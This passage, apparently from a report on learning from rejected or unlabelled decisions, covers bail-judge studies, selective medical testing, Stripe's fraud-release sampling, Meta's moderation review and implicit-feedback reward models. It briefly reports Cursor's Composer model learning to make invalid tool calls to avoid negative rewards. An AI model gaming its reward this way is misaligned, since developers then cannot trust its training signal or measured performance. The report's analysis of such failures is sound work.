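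Another option is to extend the trend. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between judges in this way to estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those in jail. In the refund example, approving 200 more claims adds 120 justified ones, so approving the last 100 would add 60, for a total of 780. This is probably too high if the claims that even a lenient reviewer rejects are less likely to be justified than the rest. With many reviewers, an analyst could check whether the trend bends.

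### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and co-authors. They had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, the risk judges had to consider under New York law. They then sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times, and applied contraction to the defendants released by the most lenient fifth.

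The strictest fifth of judges jailed 22.3 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 30.7% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had chosen the additional defendants to jail, it would have needed to jail only 11.2 points more to achieve the same reduction. If it had jailed the full 22.3 points more, it would have reduced missed court dates by 49.8%. Many of the people whom strict judges jailed were therefore less likely to miss court than others whom they released.

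The study's most quoted figures are broader in scope but rest on weaker evidence. Kleinberg and co-authors estimate that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more missed dates. Both estimates assume the algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to guess those people's outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released. A judge may also have reasons for jailing someone that a count of missed court dates leaves out, just as a reviewer may reject a draft reply for being rude even if it would solve the customer's problem.

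Ashesh Rambachan's later, more cautious study of the same city estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The closest parallel to AI oversight comes from judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, used the near-random assignment of bail cases to measure whether overrides helped. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A company that studied only its reviewers' average performance would miss the minority who improve decisions. Bail recommendations come from a simple risk score, though, and a person may find it easier to spot an error in an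 AI agent's proposal than to predict a stranger's behaviour.

### Cases that everyone rejects

Contraction depends on disagreement among reviewers. If every reviewer rejects a certain kind of claim, the logs contain no outcomes for those claims, and hiring more reviewers with the same views doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga and co-authors, identified this problem. Its example is New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, in which case even the most lenient judge can't release them to provide a comparison.

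Their remedy uses the experts' decisions as labels where the experts are confident. They first train a model to predict the human decision. Where the predicted chance of release is below a cut-off, such as 5%, they record the experts' judgement as if it were the outcome. They then train a second model on both these labels and the observed outcomes.

The method was tested on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from the home within two years of the call. The extra labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to screen out. The labels did help in a partly simulated version, where a model trained only on investigated calls did poorly, though this was visible only when the test included screened-out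 calls. However, that version was built so that staff were always right about the calls they screened out.

A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, adapts the idea to records in which one expert decides each case and cases aren't randomly assigned. In such records, apparent agreement may be the habit of one person who handles every case of that kind. The method therefore estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction, and infers agreement only when the prediction is confident and draws on several experts. On the hotline data, this improved precision for cases that staff treated as high-risk but that rarely ended in a child's removal.

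Agreement is useful evidence only if the experts don't share a mistake. Suppose all of a shop's reviewers wrongly believe that customers with new accounts are dishonest. Because they agree, their belief would be built into the training labels, and no released claim would show that it was wrong. De-Arteaga and co-authors acknowledge that observed data alone can't rule this out. They suggest a comparison across demographic groups, which can reveal signs of a shared mistake but can't establish whether there is one.

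The method that did worst on Monedo's loans treats every rejection as correct. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of filling in unknown outcomes, one of which similarly assumes that all detained defendants would have missed court. Retraining on such labels can amplify the original judgement.

Leaving rejected cases out can distort a model in the opposite direction. In the baseline model in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020), the more biased decision-makers are against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the released cases favours that group. This happens because only the group's strongest cases get through, like the refund claims without a photo that reviewers approved because the phone call was convincing.

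### Selective testing in medicine

The pseudo-label method of Chang and Wiens uses differences in how readily doctors test different groups, much as contraction uses differences between judges. It assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, group membership affects who gets a test but not who is ill. If doctors test men more readily than women with the same symptoms, the men's results provide evidence about untested women. The assumption is doubtful for diseases that affect men and women differently. The method also leaves the model's first guess unchanged where doctors test nobody.

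In the November 2026 ECG study by Schubert and colleagues, models trained on catheterised patients did worse than chance at ranking untested patients. The records came from an American emergency department, where 2,437 visits led to catheterisation and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. To find out why the ranking failed, the researchers trained separate models for different diagnoses on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had undergone coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). They applied these models to the untested American patients and compared the models' scores with heart attacks, deaths and similar events over the next 30 days.

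| Diagnosis the model learned | AUC in untested patients | Patients with an event, from lowest to highest tenth of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 | Rises from 2.7% to 30.5% |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 | Falls from 34.3% to 5.7% |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 | High at both ends |

A blocked artery usually shows on an ECG, but unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart without lasting damage, can occur with a normal one. Doctors send people with normal ECGs for invasive tests only if something else worries them, so a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of unstable angina and give healthy people high scores. Part of the reversal may also have a simpler explanation. The angina model had to distinguish angina patients from both healthy people and heart-attack patients, so it could have learned to give abnormal ECGs low scores.

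A simulation without this complication supports the main explanation. When testing was most selective, the ranking did worse than chance once illness invisible on the ECG made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. Weighting patients by their true probability of being tested, which accounted for the doctors' extra information, prevented this reversal, but weighting by a probability based only on the ECG did not.

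The researchers recommend predicting only what can be inferred from the model's inputs. For example, if a shop's log contains delivery records, the shop could train a model to detect parcels that never arrived, rather than to predict whether reviewers' approvals of all kinds turned out to be justified.

### When reviewers know more than the log

Even when reviewers rely on unrecorded information, some conclusions hold for every possible set of missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to find them. To test whether a company should replace its current rule, they fill in each missing outcome with the value that makes the current rule right. If an alternative rule is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes actually are.

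Suppose a filter would reject every claim without a photo, and none of the strict reviewer's 1,000 claims had one. The log records 600 of them as justified, 100 as unjustified and 300 as unknown. Counting the unknown claims as unjustified favours the filter as much as possible, but rejecting all the claims would still be wrong 600 times, compared with 400 for approving them all, so the filter is the worse rule. If the log contained only 450 justified claims, the test would be inconclusive.

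The full result covers two groups of people. If the current rule fails the test, a single alternative improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. The method requires some good and some bad observed outcomes for every kind of case, so it doesn't work for kinds that nobody releases. The same paper gives exact answers only when outcomes are missing at random and positivity holds. As of October 2026, Liu and co-authors had not yet published an application to real data.

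A company can also try to find out what its log omits. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing clinicians pairs of intensive-care patients and asking them to explain the treatment decisions. The pairs are chosen so that the answers are likely to reveal a factor missing from the records. Similarly, a shop could show its reviewers two claims that look identical in the log but received different decisions. If the reviewers keep mentioning the phone call, the shop could start to record what customers say on it.

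### What a company could learn about its own reviewers

A company whose reviewers share a queue could use these methods to estimate how many good outputs its strict reviewers reject and whether a model would choose better. It needs to know which reviewers could have received each item, which one did and when, and which version of the AI system produced it. If one reviewer passes an item to another, the log should keep the original assignment. Otherwise a reviewer who hands over every difficult case will look lenient and accurate. An oversight interface can assign items at random, which prevents reviewers from picking their own cases. An analyst can check that the assignment was random by comparing features such as the refund amount across reviewers.

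The company also has to measure outcomes the same way for every reviewer. Edits are a particular problem with AI outputs because if lenient reviewers improve drafts before sending them, good outcomes may reflect the reviewers' writing rather than the quality of the AI system's output.

Small caseloads make the comparison unreliable. With 100 claims per reviewer instead of 1,000, the 12-point gap in the example would have a standard error of 6.6 points. In a large team, the reviewer who looks most lenient may just have received an easy batch of claims. The company can reduce this problem by using half of the data to identify the lenient reviewers and the other half to measure their results.

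If the company ordered strict reviewers to approve more claims, they might not choose the ones a lenient colleague would, so knowing that they reject too much isn't enough to predict the result. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) studies such a quota for bail judges. It proves that it doesn't help here to make the common assumption that lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would release. Instead, it sets a limit on how often the judges would disagree, using data from panels of judges who ruled on the same cases. Suppose both of the shop's reviewers approved 900 claims and disagreed on at most 100. Each would then approve at most 50 that the other rejected, so the strict reviewer would approve between 130 and 230 unjustified claims. The shop could estimate how often they disagree by giving some claims to both reviewers.

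In practice, reviewers of AI outputs may differ less than judges do, because they often follow one set of company guidelines. If their approval rates run only from 88% to 90%, we learn little by comparing them about the 10% that even the most lenient reviewer rejects. If a guideline forbids an entire kind of output, no reviewer approves it and there is nothing to compare. In either case, the company has to obtain some of the missing outcomes. When the concern is rare but large losses, *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the possible tests by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. If two kinds of rejected refund leave equal uncertainty, the shop should test the $20 refunds before the refunds for $180 headphones.

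## Deployed systems that sample what they reject

Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses, lets through a few payments that it expects to be fraudulent so that it can find out whether they are. Social media platforms and lawyers more often have a person review a sample of what they removed or set aside, which is cheaper. This evidence concerns payments, posts and legal documents, so it applies to AI oversight by analogy.

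### Stripe's released payments

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat describes how Stripe ran into the problem. At the end of 2013, its engineers trained a model to predict whether a cardholder would dispute a payment as fraud. They trained it on payments from January to September and tested it on October's, leaving out the last two months because cardholders can take that long to notice fraud. The test went well, and Stripe began to block every payment that scored above 50 out of 100.

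A year later the engineers repeated the procedure with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse, first in the test and then in production. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so the new data contained few examples of the frauds that the old model caught. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat says this wasn't the reason for such a large drop. In the abstract for a 2015 talk with the same title, he adds that a model trained on such data will lean towards the fraud that its predecessor missed. If it then replaces the predecessor, the kinds of fraud that the predecessor caught may get through again.

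Stripe could see the damage, but in the lending simulations by Chien and colleagues, the damaged models looked slightly better than the undamaged ones on observed data.

The first remedy was to release each high-scoring payment with a probability of 5%. Manapat illustrates it with invented numbers:

| Score | Payments | Released | Fraudulent among released | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
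| Up to 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each released high-scoring payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the 4,000 frauds among those released imply 80,000 in total above the threshold. Recall, the share of all fraud that the threshold catches, is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Precision, the share of high-scoring payments that are fraudulent, is 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. The other 1,000 released payments were legitimate, so the threshold rejects about 20,000 legitimate payments.

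The next model trains only on payments that went through, and each released high-scoring payment gets a weight of 20, whether or not it proved fraudulent. This is inverse propensity scoring with a propensity that the engineers set. Without the releases, frauds would make up 1.1% of the training data (10,000 of 900,000). With the releases and the weights, they make up 9%, the same share as among all one million payments. The engineers use the same weights when they test the model.

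Manapat recommends exploring mainly near the threshold instead of releasing a flat 5%. The probability of release would fall as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. He describes the limit as a budget. A risk team might allow the engineers to lose $10,000 a month to fraud they knowingly let through. At $50 per fraudulent payment, that covers 200 frauds. The engineers could then release 250 payments at the 80% fraud rate in the example, or 400 near the threshold, where perhaps half are fraudulent.

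For every payment, the program logs an identifier, the score, the release probability, the decision the threshold alone would have produced, and the action it took after the random draw. It logs the outcome later if the payment went through.

With such a log, engineers can test any number of thresholds or models on the same data, whereas a live A/B test compares only the versions that are running. Manapat's example has four payments with known outcomes. The payments that scored 10 and 45 went through as usual and each have a weight of 1. The one that scored 45 was fraudulent. Another fraudulent payment, with a score of 65, had a release probability of 0.2, so its weight is 5. A legitimate payment with a score between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4.

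| Block scores above | Total weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

On these four payments, raising the threshold from 50 to 62 would stop the wrong rejections without letting more fraud through. Real decisions need far more data. Manapat suggests recalculating the figures on many random resamples of the log to see how much the figures vary.

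One practical problem is that payments aren't independent, since a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40%. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session. An AI agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected proposal would create the same problem.

Stripe's estimates of precision and recall, tracked over a rolling 90 days, were also noisy at first. A payment with a release probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so in the example above a single such fraud would raise the estimated total from 90,000 to 100,000 until it dropped out of the 90-day window.

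Manapat says Stripe used the method, but he doesn't give its actual release rates, its losses or how much accuracy the weighted data restored. In the 2018 talk *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan, another Stripe engineer, lists this kind of evaluation among three problems that the company had solved. Stripe's later article *How we built it* reports that the system blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Any such figure depends on an estimate of how blocked payments would have turned out.

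### How posts reach a moderator

In moderation, by contrast, the label is a reviewer's decision, and reviewers see only a small fraction of posts. A platform therefore lacks labels for most of the posts it leaves up and for those its software removes automatically.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the review queues at Facebook. A review job begins when a user reports a post or a classifier flags it. Software sorts the jobs by features such as language and suspected violation. It can rank them by how severe the violation seems and how many people are likely to see the post, relative to the time a review takes. A reviewer then clears the post, acts on it or passes it to a colleague. The labels therefore overrepresent posts that already looked suspicious and were likely to spread. Facebook used the paper's simulator to plan staffing, but the published charts show simulated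 data with the scales disguised.

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain how Facebook's owner, Meta, made its ranking learn from reviews. As of December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers examined more than 2 million items a day. Many separate risk models score each post, one for hate speech and another for nudity, for example, and their scores aren't comparable. The system combines them in five steps:

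1. Divide each risk model's scores into bins. For each bin, use past reviews to estimate a multiplier that turns the score into a severity.
2. Raise the multiplier by a bonus for uncertainty, σ√(ln(1/δ)/Σx²). Here x stands for the scores of the reviewed posts in the bin, σ for the noise in their severity, and δ for the accepted chance of error.
3. Take the highest of the resulting severities as the prediction for the post.
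4. Combine it with the post's expected views, and give reviewers the posts whose potential harm is growing fastest.
5. Update the estimates every five minutes, with less weight on older reviews.

Quadrupling the number of similar reviews halves the bonus. Because old reviews lose weight, the bonus for a neglected risk model should grow back over time. The system can also learn quickly about a new risk model. After a European football championship final, some users posted racist messages about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta wrote a rule specifically to flag these messages, and the system can learn from reviews how much weight to give such a rule.

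Meta deployed this system after a live test in August 2021, in which reviewers handled 963,908 jobs under the new ranking and 1,184,526 under the old one. With the same reviewer capacity, the new ranking increased the value of the reviewed content by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%), so the true gain could be small. Meta measured value as severity multiplied by expected views (plus a constant). It estimated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. Meta chose an upper confidence bound over Thompson sampling based on a simulator that replayed 30 days of past data, rather than the live test.

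The measure of success covers only content that reviewers saw, so it can't show how much harmful content they never saw. The exploration also excludes the clearest violations, which software removes without review. Exploration can therefore help Meta find bad posts that are still up, but it does little to find good posts that the software took down.

### Reviewing a post for the sake of its label

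Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that an uncertainty bonus isn't enough when only reviewed posts get labels. The bonus favours posts whose review might prevent a lot of harm, but it ignores that the label from a review also helps the software classify later posts that no person will see.

They demonstrate the problem in a simulation with two kinds of post. Half the posts of the first kind are harmful, and each stays visible for 10,000 periods. Of the second kind, 95% are harmful, and each stays visible for 1,000 periods. Only posts of the first kind arrive during the first 5,000 periods, and after that the two kinds arrive in a ratio of 60 to 40. The optimistic method admits a post to review if the harm that review might prevent outweighs the length of the queue, and reviewers serve the longer queue first.

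The queue for the first kind was always longer, so in 100,000 periods the reviewers saw no posts of the second kind. The software never learned that nearly all of these posts were harmful, so it left them up. With a few labels, it would have removed them automatically and been right 95% of the time.

Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for labels. If the confidence interval for the average harm of a kind of post extends well to both sides of zero, it is unclear whether to keep or remove such posts, so the software sends the next post of that kind to the label queue. Reviewers serve this queue first, but it holds at most one post at a time, so it can't overwhelm them. In the simulation, the method soon identified the second kind of post as harmful.

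They also prove a limit on the average loss, compared with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but knows how harmful each kind of post is. If ℓ is the longest time a post stays up, the loss from using only the AI or only human review can grow in proportion to ℓ. With the label queue, the limit grows roughly in proportion to √ℓ once the system has run for long enough, so a hundredfold increase in ℓ raises it about tenfold.

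This work is theory and simulation, and it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The failure also depends on the set-up, since the optimistic method did review both kinds when they stayed visible for about equally long. Lykouris and Weng describe Meta's ranking as a similar optimistic method, but they did not test it on Meta's data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which language models pass work to busy experts, and feedback again arrives only after an expert finishes a review.

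A company that sends only its AI agent's riskiest-looking actions to reviewers could make the same mistake. If reviewers never see a common, low-value kind of action, the company won't learn whether its automatic rule for that kind is right.

### Second looks at removed posts

Meta estimates how many removals are wrong by having people relabel samples of content it has acted against. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The company expresses the uncertainty as a 95% range. It says the samples represent most, but not yet all, of its enforcement actions.

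Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake by the labellers' judgement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which first published global precision, also reported that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly. This measure is more flattering because its denominator includes content Meta took no action on. Hundreds of billions of items were posted that quarter, and for 200 billion items the 0.1% ceiling would be 200 million mistaken removals.

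Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the company estimates wrong removals separately for each type of violation. Suppose it removes 100 million items as spam with 98% precision and 5 million as incitement to violence with 80% precision. Then 2 million of the spam removals and 1 million of the incitement removals are wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9%, and applying it to the incitement removals would give an estimate of only about 143,000 wrong ones. A company that reviews an AI agent's refunds and its file deletions would make the same mistake if it used one overall rate for both.

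Repeated sampling can also reveal sudden changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the number of wrong removals more than doubled during part of the fourth quarter of 2025. Complaints might have shown signs of such a rise, but counting them would have missed the wrong removals that nobody complained about.

The labellers can be wrong too. Makhijani and colleagues mention a Facebook tool called CLARA, which estimates reviewers' error rates from their decisions. Meta has said it will use AI to help measure how much violating content people see. If similar models both removed content and checked the removals, they could make the same mistakes.

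*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh et al., 2025) describes a system Meta has deployed to respond to accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of users' data. The possible responses range from disabling the account to doing nothing. For each response, a model predicts later scraping, days of activity and bug reports. The system chooses among them using a form of Thompson sampling, so it can leave a suspicious account alone and record its later activity.

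In two-week live tests against hand-written rules, scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to ordinary users. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to how mature the old and new systems were on each platform. When they saw signs that the system was acting against too many people on the mobile website, they added another measure of user experience, and the number of users who left fell by 68%. The paper's exploration setting of 0.05 controls the noise in the predictions, not the share of suspicious accounts that Meta released.

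### Sampling the discard pile in legal review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of files and hand over the "responsive" documents, meaning those relevant to the other side's requests. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, a model ranks the rest, and the lawyers read from the top until they decide to stop. The documents left unread are called the discard pile or null set. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of these documents and count the responsive ones that the search missed.

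*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers read 1,078 discarded documents and find three responsive ones. With 95% confidence, between 0.06% and 0.81% of the pile is responsive, or 60 to 810 documents in a pile of about 100,000. If the team has found 4,000 responsive documents elsewhere, its recall is between 4,000/4,810 and 4,000/4,060, or 83% to 99%.

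The elusion rate alone is a poor measure of recall. Three responsive documents in a sample of 1,078 imply about 278 in the whole discard pile. That is a modest loss if the team has found 4,000 responsive documents, but if it has found only 400, it has missed about 41% of the total. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the documentation for a widely used review program, therefore also describes a broader test that estimates recall and the share of all documents that are responsive.

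Estimating recall directly can require a lot of review. If 3% of a collection is responsive, a random sample needs about 13,300 documents to include 400 responsive ones, which give the recall estimate a margin of error of up to five percentage points. The elusion test requires less review because it uses the number of responsive documents the team has already found.

But that shortcut leaves out human reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people marked responsive and non-responsive. Suppose reviewers had read 500 responsive documents and wrongly rejected them. The elusion test would still suggest a recall of about 94%, because it samples only the unread pile, when the true figure was 84%. This matters a great deal for AI oversight, because the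 rejections in question are made by people. A company that checked only the proposals its software had filtered out would miss its reviewers' mistakes.

Courts have encouraged parties to sample the documents their searches reject. *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022), a paper from the legal services company Consilio, quotes a 2008 ruling that a party must be ready to show that its search method was appropriate and properly carried out. It also quotes a later ruling that recommends randomly sampling the null set (the documents a search did not return), even for ordinary keyword searches.

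The test's reliability depends on the rule for when to stop, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a good result will sometimes pass by luck. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most stopping rules for reviews with continuous retraining lacked valid statistical guarantees, which had discouraged some lawyers from using them. They developed rules with such guarantees and showed that going beyond the recall target, which earlier evaluations had treated as harmless, is a major source of unnecessary cost.

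*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) applied the legal workflow to moderation. In simulations on 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 ASKfm exchanges, it reduced the cost of finding 80% of the abusive items by 20% to 55%. Every item was already labeled, so the researchers could calculate recall without sampling. The results support using a model to choose what moderators read, but they don't test elusion sampling.

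### What each method recovers and who pays

| Method | What it recovers | Main cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's random release | Outcome: whether the cardholder disputes the payment | Fraud that the company could have blocked | The merchant, unless Stripe repays the loss |
| Meta's relabelling of removed posts | Second judgement: whether the post broke the rules | Reviewers' time | Meta |
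| Meta's exploration in the review queue | First judgement of posts still online | Time taken from more suspicious posts | Meta, and users who see harmful posts for longer |
| Elusion test | Judgement of documents nobody has read | Lawyers' time | The party that searches its files |

Stripe's method is the only one of the four that yields outcomes, though these are imperfect because a cardholder who never notices a fraud won't dispute it. It is also the only one whose cost falls largely on outsiders. Manapat explains that the merchant has to return the money after a dispute, but he doesn't say whether Stripe compensated merchants for the fraudulent payments it deliberately let through. But merchants gained some legitimate sales that the threshold would have blocked.

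The other methods can work without releasing what they reject, partly because a careful second reader can come close to the right answer on the questions they ask reviewers. Whether a post breaks a rule or a document is relevant to a lawsuit depends mainly on its content and context. Payment fraud is harder to judge this way because it depends on who made the payment, which a second review may not establish. Rejections of AI outputs include both types. A second reviewer can judge whether a draft reply was rude, but not whether the $180 headphones were faulty.

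## Feedback from users of language models

Users of chatbots and coding assistants also judge output, and may rate an answer, copy it, accept a line of code or do nothing. Unlike a reviewer, a user responds after the system has released the output, so doing nothing doesn't reject it. Developers often record it as a rejection anyway, which gives the training data the same kind of error as a log of wrong rejections. The studies below concern language models, though most simulate the users.

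### How a click becomes a training example

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a "Love" reaction. Each of the 1 million training examples is labeled 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The developers repeated positive examples until those examples made up 10% of the set. The other 90% are replies without a reaction, including any that users liked but didn't react to.

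RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer types something else or 10 seconds pass. The plugin therefore reports a rejection even when the programmer is still reading after 10 seconds or types an improved version of the suggestion. The improved version could be more useful for training than a rejection, because it shows what the programmer wanted, but the plugin reports only the rejection.

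Selection affects user feedback at three points. The system selects which output to show, so users cannot respond to the drafts it discards. Users then decide whether to respond, and developers decide which responses to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, describes classifiers that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers use these predictions to select replies for fine-tuning, so a wrong prediction can exclude a good reply that no user ever saw.

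A rule for discarding data can also change how the model behaves. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls, which daily.dev describes as a way to avoid negative rewards. To correct this, Cursor counted invalid calls as failures, according to Daily Dose of DS.

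### Answers that users liked but didn't copy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from signals such as copying. Let Y* = 1 if the user likes an answer, T = 1 if the user is in a position to act on that opinion, and Y = 1 if the log records a copy. Then

Y = Y* × T

A copy means that both are 1, but a missing copy can mean three different things:

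| Group | Y* | T | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer and copied it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Would have copied a good answer but disliked this one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Liked the answer but had no reason to copy it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disliked the answer and wouldn't have copied it anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mix of feedback depends on the type of conversation. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

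ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates a, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates b, the probability that the user would act. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

a(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

Call this probability w, and set w = 1 for copied answers. The training loss is

−(1/n) Σ [w log a + (1 − w) log(1 − a)]

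so an uncopied answer counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. Training alternates between recalculating w and updating the two networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on users' true preferences, provided that the estimated group probabilities are correct. That is a lot to ask, because the log shows how often users copy, which is the product ab, but not a and b separately. Suppose users copied 100 of 1,000 answers of one kind. Two very different explanations fit:

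| Group | Users like 80% of answers and copy an eighth of those | Users like 20% of answers and copy half of those |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 100 | 100 |
| Liked, not copied | 700 | 100 |
| Disliked, would have copied a good answer | 25 | 400 |
| Disliked, wouldn't have copied anyway | 175 | 400 |

If training starts from either explanation, it stays there, apart from the effect of a small smoothing term, because the average of w already equals a. Which explanation the method reaches therefore depends on something else, such as how the networks generalise from other kinds of answer.

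In the experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated user actions, such as copying an answer, from three datasets of explicit ratings. They converted each rating to "liked" or "disliked", set the probability that a user would act on each answer according to its true rating, and drew the actions at random. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true ratings that each reward model explained on unaltered test data.

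| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best variant of IPS or doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Best other baseline | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS and the doubly robust method did poorly because they adjust for unequal response rates but still treat every uncopied answer as disliked. ImplicitRM only modestly outperformed the best of the other baselines, and one of them had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's correction matters most when few satisfied users respond. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's when users responded to 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 higher when they responded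 to 90%.

The researchers also fine-tuned two chat models with the reward models trained on the safety dataset, and had another language model rate the safety of the replies. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the score on the HarmBench test was 0.838 when uncopied answers counted as disliked, 0.906 with the best alternative method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the scores were 0.765, 0.841 and 0.883. These gains show that errors in the reward model carry over to the chat model. The gains could be smaller with real users, because ImplicitRM counts every copy as approval, and people also copy text by accident or to complain about it.

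### Ratings from dissatisfied users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record dislike explicitly, but the users who press them aren't typical. Unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating, so outcomes are missing not at random. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies how much this distorts estimates of a system's quality.

Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. All of these explanations predict those counts:

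| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 4% | 28% |

The log supplies two counts, and there are three unknowns. More conversations would make the counts more precise without resolving this. If a developer knows κ, the number of times more likely a dissatisfied user is to leave a rating, the share of good answers q follows from

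q/(1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up)/(thumbs-down)

Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys in which the ratio of negative to positive feedback is between 1.5 and 6. If κ is in that range, between 39% and 72% of the answers in the example are good.

The researchers tested several corrections on 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, counting an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. By that standard, 62% were good. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics, dropped about half because they fit no topic, and simulated users whose response rates varied by topic. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

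The plain average of the simulated ratings was 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it corrects for some topics attracting more ratings but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic. The most successful method added two rough assumptions, that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Its estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

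The test favoured the method, because the simulated response rates of satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly the value the method assumed. In a version where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the method was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can work out both assumptions from its feedback dashboard, but converting thumbs-up counts to response rates itself requires a guess at the system's quality.

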